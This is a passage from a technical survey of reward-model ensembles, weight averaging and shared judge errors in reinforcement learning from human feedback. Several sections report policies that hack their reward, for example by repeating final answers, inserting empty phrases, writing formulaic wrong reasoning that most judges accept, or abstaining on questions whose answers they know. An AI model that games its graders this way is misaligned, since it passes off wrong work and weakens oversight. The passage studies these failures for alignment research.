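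The heads all receive the same features from the backbone, so if those features don't distinguish a good answer from a hack, no head can. The members of Gleave and Irving's ensemble shared only a starting point, and they were already too similar. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this earlier result may have been specific to summarization, since their own questions were more varied. Their three full reward models also came from one pretrained model, so the experiment shows that heads can match an ensemble whose members differ in fine-tuning seed, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found to be the weaker kind.

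*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) freezes the pretrained weights W, which all members share, and trains a separate low-rank adapter for each member. The adapter for member n consists of two narrow matrices with few entries, Aₙ and Bₙ, whose product is added to W, so the member's weights are W + BₙAₙ. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained parameters of five members together totaled only 1.25% of the full model's parameter count.

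Ordinary adapters turned out too similar. The members' disagreement rose quickly early in training, but after that it hardly distinguished good answers from those of overoptimized policies. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the matrices A₁ to A₅ and added a term to the training objective that favors many independent rows in the stack. Maximizing the rank directly is too hard, so the term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With this term, disagreement grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

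In the summarization test, a policy trained on the mean of these more varied members still clearly overoptimized, and only subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the reward stopped it. The labels in this test came from a gold reward model, not from people. The term used to vary the members pushes their weights apart, which does not guarantee that their errors differ.

### Averaging the weights

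Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge the reward models themselves instead of their scores. They fine-tune M reward models with weights φ₁, …, φ_M and average the weights,

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M,

which leaves one reward model that costs no more to run than any of the originals.

The members' weights can be averaged because all the members come from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks normally produces a useless model. Ramé and colleagues found that a blend of two such related reward models is at least as accurate as the average of their separate accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. To make the members differ while keeping them close, they varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step). They also started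 members from different checkpoints of a single earlier fine-tuning run.

"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" argues that averaging reward models' weights can be better than averaging their scores. In its simplified model, a reward model extracts features from an answer and then combines them in a final layer, and each training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to pⱼ. Averaging the weights multiplies the feature by pⱼ in the extractor and again in the final layer, so its influence is proportional to pⱼ². A quirk that one run in five picks up therefore keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged.

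An experiment with 25% of the training labels flipped fits this account. The weight-averaged reward model learned fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaged ensemble did, and its accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar models was higher by less than one percentage point.

The main test of weight averaging used reinforcement learning to train policies to summarize Reddit posts. A large PaLM model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. A policy trained on the weight average of six reward models beat a policy trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak quality. Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with score averaging using only two reward models, because of the computation required, and weight averaging did better.

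The formula also shows that a feature every run learns (pⱼ = 1) keeps its full influence, so if all the members reward long summaries, the average will too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. The method also cannot combine reward models with different pretraining or architectures, which are the more effective sources of difference. And because it produces only one score, it leaves no disagreement to penalize.

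Fu and Xue's method, first posted in December 2025, trains the varied parts inside a single reward model. They make eight copies of each chosen layer. One copy, the shared expert, processes every word, while a router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each word. After training on preference comparisons, they merge the eight copies into one layer, with a fixed weight of 0.75 for the shared expert and learned weights for the rest. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary reward model but takes about twice as long to train.

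On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the version with six active experts produced a policy that won 22% of comparisons against a policy trained on the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The version with four active experts lost more often than it won. Both policies' gold scores still declined after peaking. The baselines were also weak, since the single reward model predicted people's choices about helpfulness with 44.6% accuracy, worse than guessing. All the experts start as identical copies and learn from the same data, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid a bias in that data.

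### Use in released models

At least one developer has used weight averaging in a released model. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind trained these openly available models with reinforcement learning that used an improved version of WARM, averaging the weights of reward models trained on human feedback. Other rewards came from running the model's code and checking math answers against known solutions. The report does not give the number of reward models averaged or compare the results with those of a single reward model, so it shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it reduced reward hacking.

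Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction tuning as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new mode in which the model reasons before answering. Gemma 4 may therefore still use weight averaging, but the section on instruction tuning does not mention reward models, so it does not confirm this.

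## Errors that all the reward models share

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds still let five hacks through, because their members made the same mistakes about lists, length and copying. To see what such mistakes do to a merged score, split the score that member i gives to an answer y into three parts:

rᵢ(y) = q(y) + s(y) + eᵢ(y).

Here q is the answer's true quality, s is the shared error and eᵢ is the member's own error. Suppose that each member's total error, s + eᵢ, has variance σ², and that the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of it. If the members' own errors are independent of one another and of s, then ρ is also the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging k members leaves s as it was and divides the variance of the own errors by k, which gives the earlier formula for the variance of the mean's error, σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. With m independent members the variance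 would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members,

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Five reward models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent models. Ten are equivalent to about 1.82, and adding more can never raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ = 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A judgment counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never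 raise that number above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same error rates. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

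Some of these items are ambiguous, but even on the 179 where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli tested the judges on a fixed classification task and trained no policy against them, so the result doesn't measure how much their errors overlap on answers from a policy trained to score well with them.

### What a search does with the remaining error

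The variance describes typical errors, but best-of-n looks for unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the overstatement, the amount by which the merged score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the merged errors of the n answers, setting aside any constant that the members add to every answer to the same prompt. The overstatement is one of these errors, so it can't exceed the largest. If the errors average zero and extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, then for any a > 0

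E[max zᵢ] ≤ (1/a) · log Σ E[exp(a·zᵢ)] ≤ (log n)/a + a·v/2.

The first step works because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials. The right-hand side is smallest at a = √(2 log n / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n).

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the limit is 3.0 for a single reward model, 2.4 for five members with ρ = 0.5 and 1.4 for five independent members. Increasing n to 10,000 raises the limit for the five correlated members to 3.3, above the single model's limit at n = 100. An ensemble with a large shared error therefore allows only a limited amount of extra search.

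A similar argument shows that, on average, the chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this limit. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the shortfall in quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

Best-of-n draws answers from a fixed model, so a value of v measured on that model's answers stays valid. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards new answers, on which the errors may be larger and may no longer average zero. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee covers reinforcement learning only if its assumptions about the errors still hold as the policy changes.

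### Why disagreement does not reveal a shared error

It would help to estimate s from the scores themselves, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer, add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

rᵢ = (q + h) + (s − h) + eᵢ.

If five reward models all give an extra point to longer summaries, the longer summaries may be a point better, or all five models may overrate them by a point. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can show which is true.

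Disagreement among reward models reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has variance σ², any two models' errors have correlation ρ, and all the models add the same constant to their scores for a given prompt. The expected variance among k scores is then σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. For five models with σ² = 1, this is 0.8 if their errors are independent and 0.08 if ρ = 0.9, while the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.2 to 0.92. The ensemble with less disagreement is therefore less reliable in this example, and a variance penalty would do little to correct its errors.

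A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) may seem to contradict this. It concerns a policy that optimally balances the mean of k reward models against a KL penalty. As k grows, the gap between this policy's expected true reward and what it would have earned by training on the true reward shrinks at the rate k^(−1/2). Quadrupling the number of reward models should thus roughly halve the gap.

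The theorem assumes that the reward models are drawn independently from a distribution whose average is the true reward for every answer, which means s(y) is zero everywhere. If the average is q + s, adding reward models brings the policy closer to the one that training on q + s would produce. Retraining on the same comparisons with new random seeds does not correct the average, because every run learns from any bias in them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

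Their analysis also shows why a modest shared error can have a large effect. The ideal policy gives an answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/c], where c is the coefficient of the KL penalty. An error of s shared by all members therefore multiplies the answer's weight by exp(s/c). If every member overrates an answer by 1 point and c is 0.1, its weight is about 22,000 times too large. Averaging more members reduces the contribution of their individual errors to the exponent but leaves s/c unchanged.

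### Experiments with several judges

The four-judge ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, by Rentschler and Roberts, did not prevent reward hacking, even though its reward averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities of "Yes", which is stricter than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three judges give 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 31%. A wrong solution could therefore earn a high reward only if nearly all the judges gave it a high probability.

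With a single judge, the policy learned to repeat its final answer many times and to insert empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". With four judges, it again learned to write formulaic reasoning that most of them accepted, even though the solutions were wrong.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether wrong answers that fool one judge also fool others. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The required format left it little room to reason, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94% but did not improve accuracy.

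Zhou then showed the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three did, which is the minimum rule applied to yes/no verdicts. The Llama and Gemma judges were not used in the training. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% after training. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem either.

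The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the policy's share of wrong answers. When the policies could reason step by step, their accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 percentage points. In the restricted format, the gap was 74 points.

Afrin and Shihab's audit found more favorable results for ensembles. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each math problem, and reward models chose among them. Averaging the scores of five reward models reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on the audit's common scale, compared with the average single reward model. It also led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The ensemble therefore reduced the overstatement more clearly than it improved the choices.

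No rule was clearly better than the mean. On the 120 test problems, the mean picked a correct solution for 12, and the minimum and the variance penalty each picked one for 13. The audit covers one task and one weak generator, which solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and it did not train a policy.

### A doubt that five judges shared

The shared errors described so far are overratings, which a policy can exploit, but judges can also underrate the same correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied the effect of this in 814 training runs, in which Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the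 answer.

The graders were answer keys, language-model judges, or sets of verdicts the researchers had edited by hand. With an ordinary threshold, a judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In some runs, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly before training. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training, but only 1% of present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the former capitals it had refused to give, so it had not forgotten most of them.

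To test whether the grader's verdicts on the 12 answers were the cause, Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts. They used a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them.

A jury of five judges, deciding by majority and set to accept 35% of answers, did not prevent the loss of known answers. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers from Qwen and 10 of the 12 from Llama, and the trained policies abstained on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known before training. Individual judges at the same strictness had caused losses of 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama. Strictness explains part of this, since random rejections that led to equally frequent abstention caused losses of 19% and 50%. But the judges also tended to reject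 the same correct answers, and when one of four judges rejected one, at least two of the other three did too in 76% to 88% of cases.

Overall, the jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. At a looser setting, it accepted about as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did but rejected only two and four of the 12, while the single judges rejected four to eight. Training a policy with that looser jury might have preserved more of the category, but Yue and Vance did not test this.

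Not all judges' mistakes spread this way. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen at random. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, as expected by chance. The policy had memorized individual wrong answers that the grader accepted. By contrast, a doubt about a recognizable kind of question gave the policy a rule it could apply elsewhere.

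### Checks against known answers

An error that all the members share can't be detected from their scores, so correcting it requires information from outside the ensemble. On a small share of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer before asking whether the policy's answer was correct. Accuracy remained stable through long training when they did this on 10% of prompts, and declined slightly but did not collapse when they did it on 1%.

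Rentschler and Roberts tested this with a single judge, not the ensemble of four. That judge was the policy itself, so its judgments changed as the policy trained. They suggest that the known answers anchored its standard of correctness. Fixed outside judges do not learn as the policy trains, so the result does not establish that 1% would be enough for an ensemble of them.

Such a check requires prompts with known answers and a reliable way to compare the policy's answer with the known one. In grade-school mathematics, for example, a program can compare the two numbers. The prompts should also resemble the rest of the training data, and the policy must not be able to recognize them, or it could behave well only on those prompts.

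An answer key can be wrong. On one of Yue and Vance's three sets of questions, the key compared short strings of text and rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers. After training with this key, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and its true reward was slightly lower than before training. On the questions about capitals, where the key was more reliable, the policies trained with it lost at most 2% of the former capitals they had known.

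Measuring the shared error precisely takes far more data than Rentschler and Roberts used to stabilize training. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the overstatement from 80 pairs of answers with known correctness. The statistical margin was about 0.61, while the variance they wanted to measure was about 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take around 100,000 pairs.

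When problems have definite solutions but no one has the answers, a judge can solve them itself. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was asked to redo the calculation while looking at the policy's answer. Making it commit to its own answer before using the policy's reduced this to 1.2%. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake as the policy, so this method works only on problems the judge can usually solve.

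A summary, a piece of advice or a doctor's note has no single correct version to compare it against. Using another language model as the standard doesn't solve this, because its errors are unknown too. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

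For such tasks the outside information has to come from people, and it matters which answers they review. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of expert labels to correct a judge before a policy trains against it. If the judge overrates only a few rare answers, experts who review the starting model's ordinary output will seldom see them, although training will later make them common. In a simplified model, the number of ordinary answers experts must label grows in inverse proportion to how often the overrated ones occur.

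Dandapanthula and colleagues instead select answers from a model already optimized against the uncorrected judge, giving extra weight to answers it rarely produces. In the simplified model, the number of labels needed no longer depends on how rare the overrated answers were at the start. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with these answers reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the starting model's answers did not. The method's guarantee assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to the experts', which is usually impossible to verify in advance.
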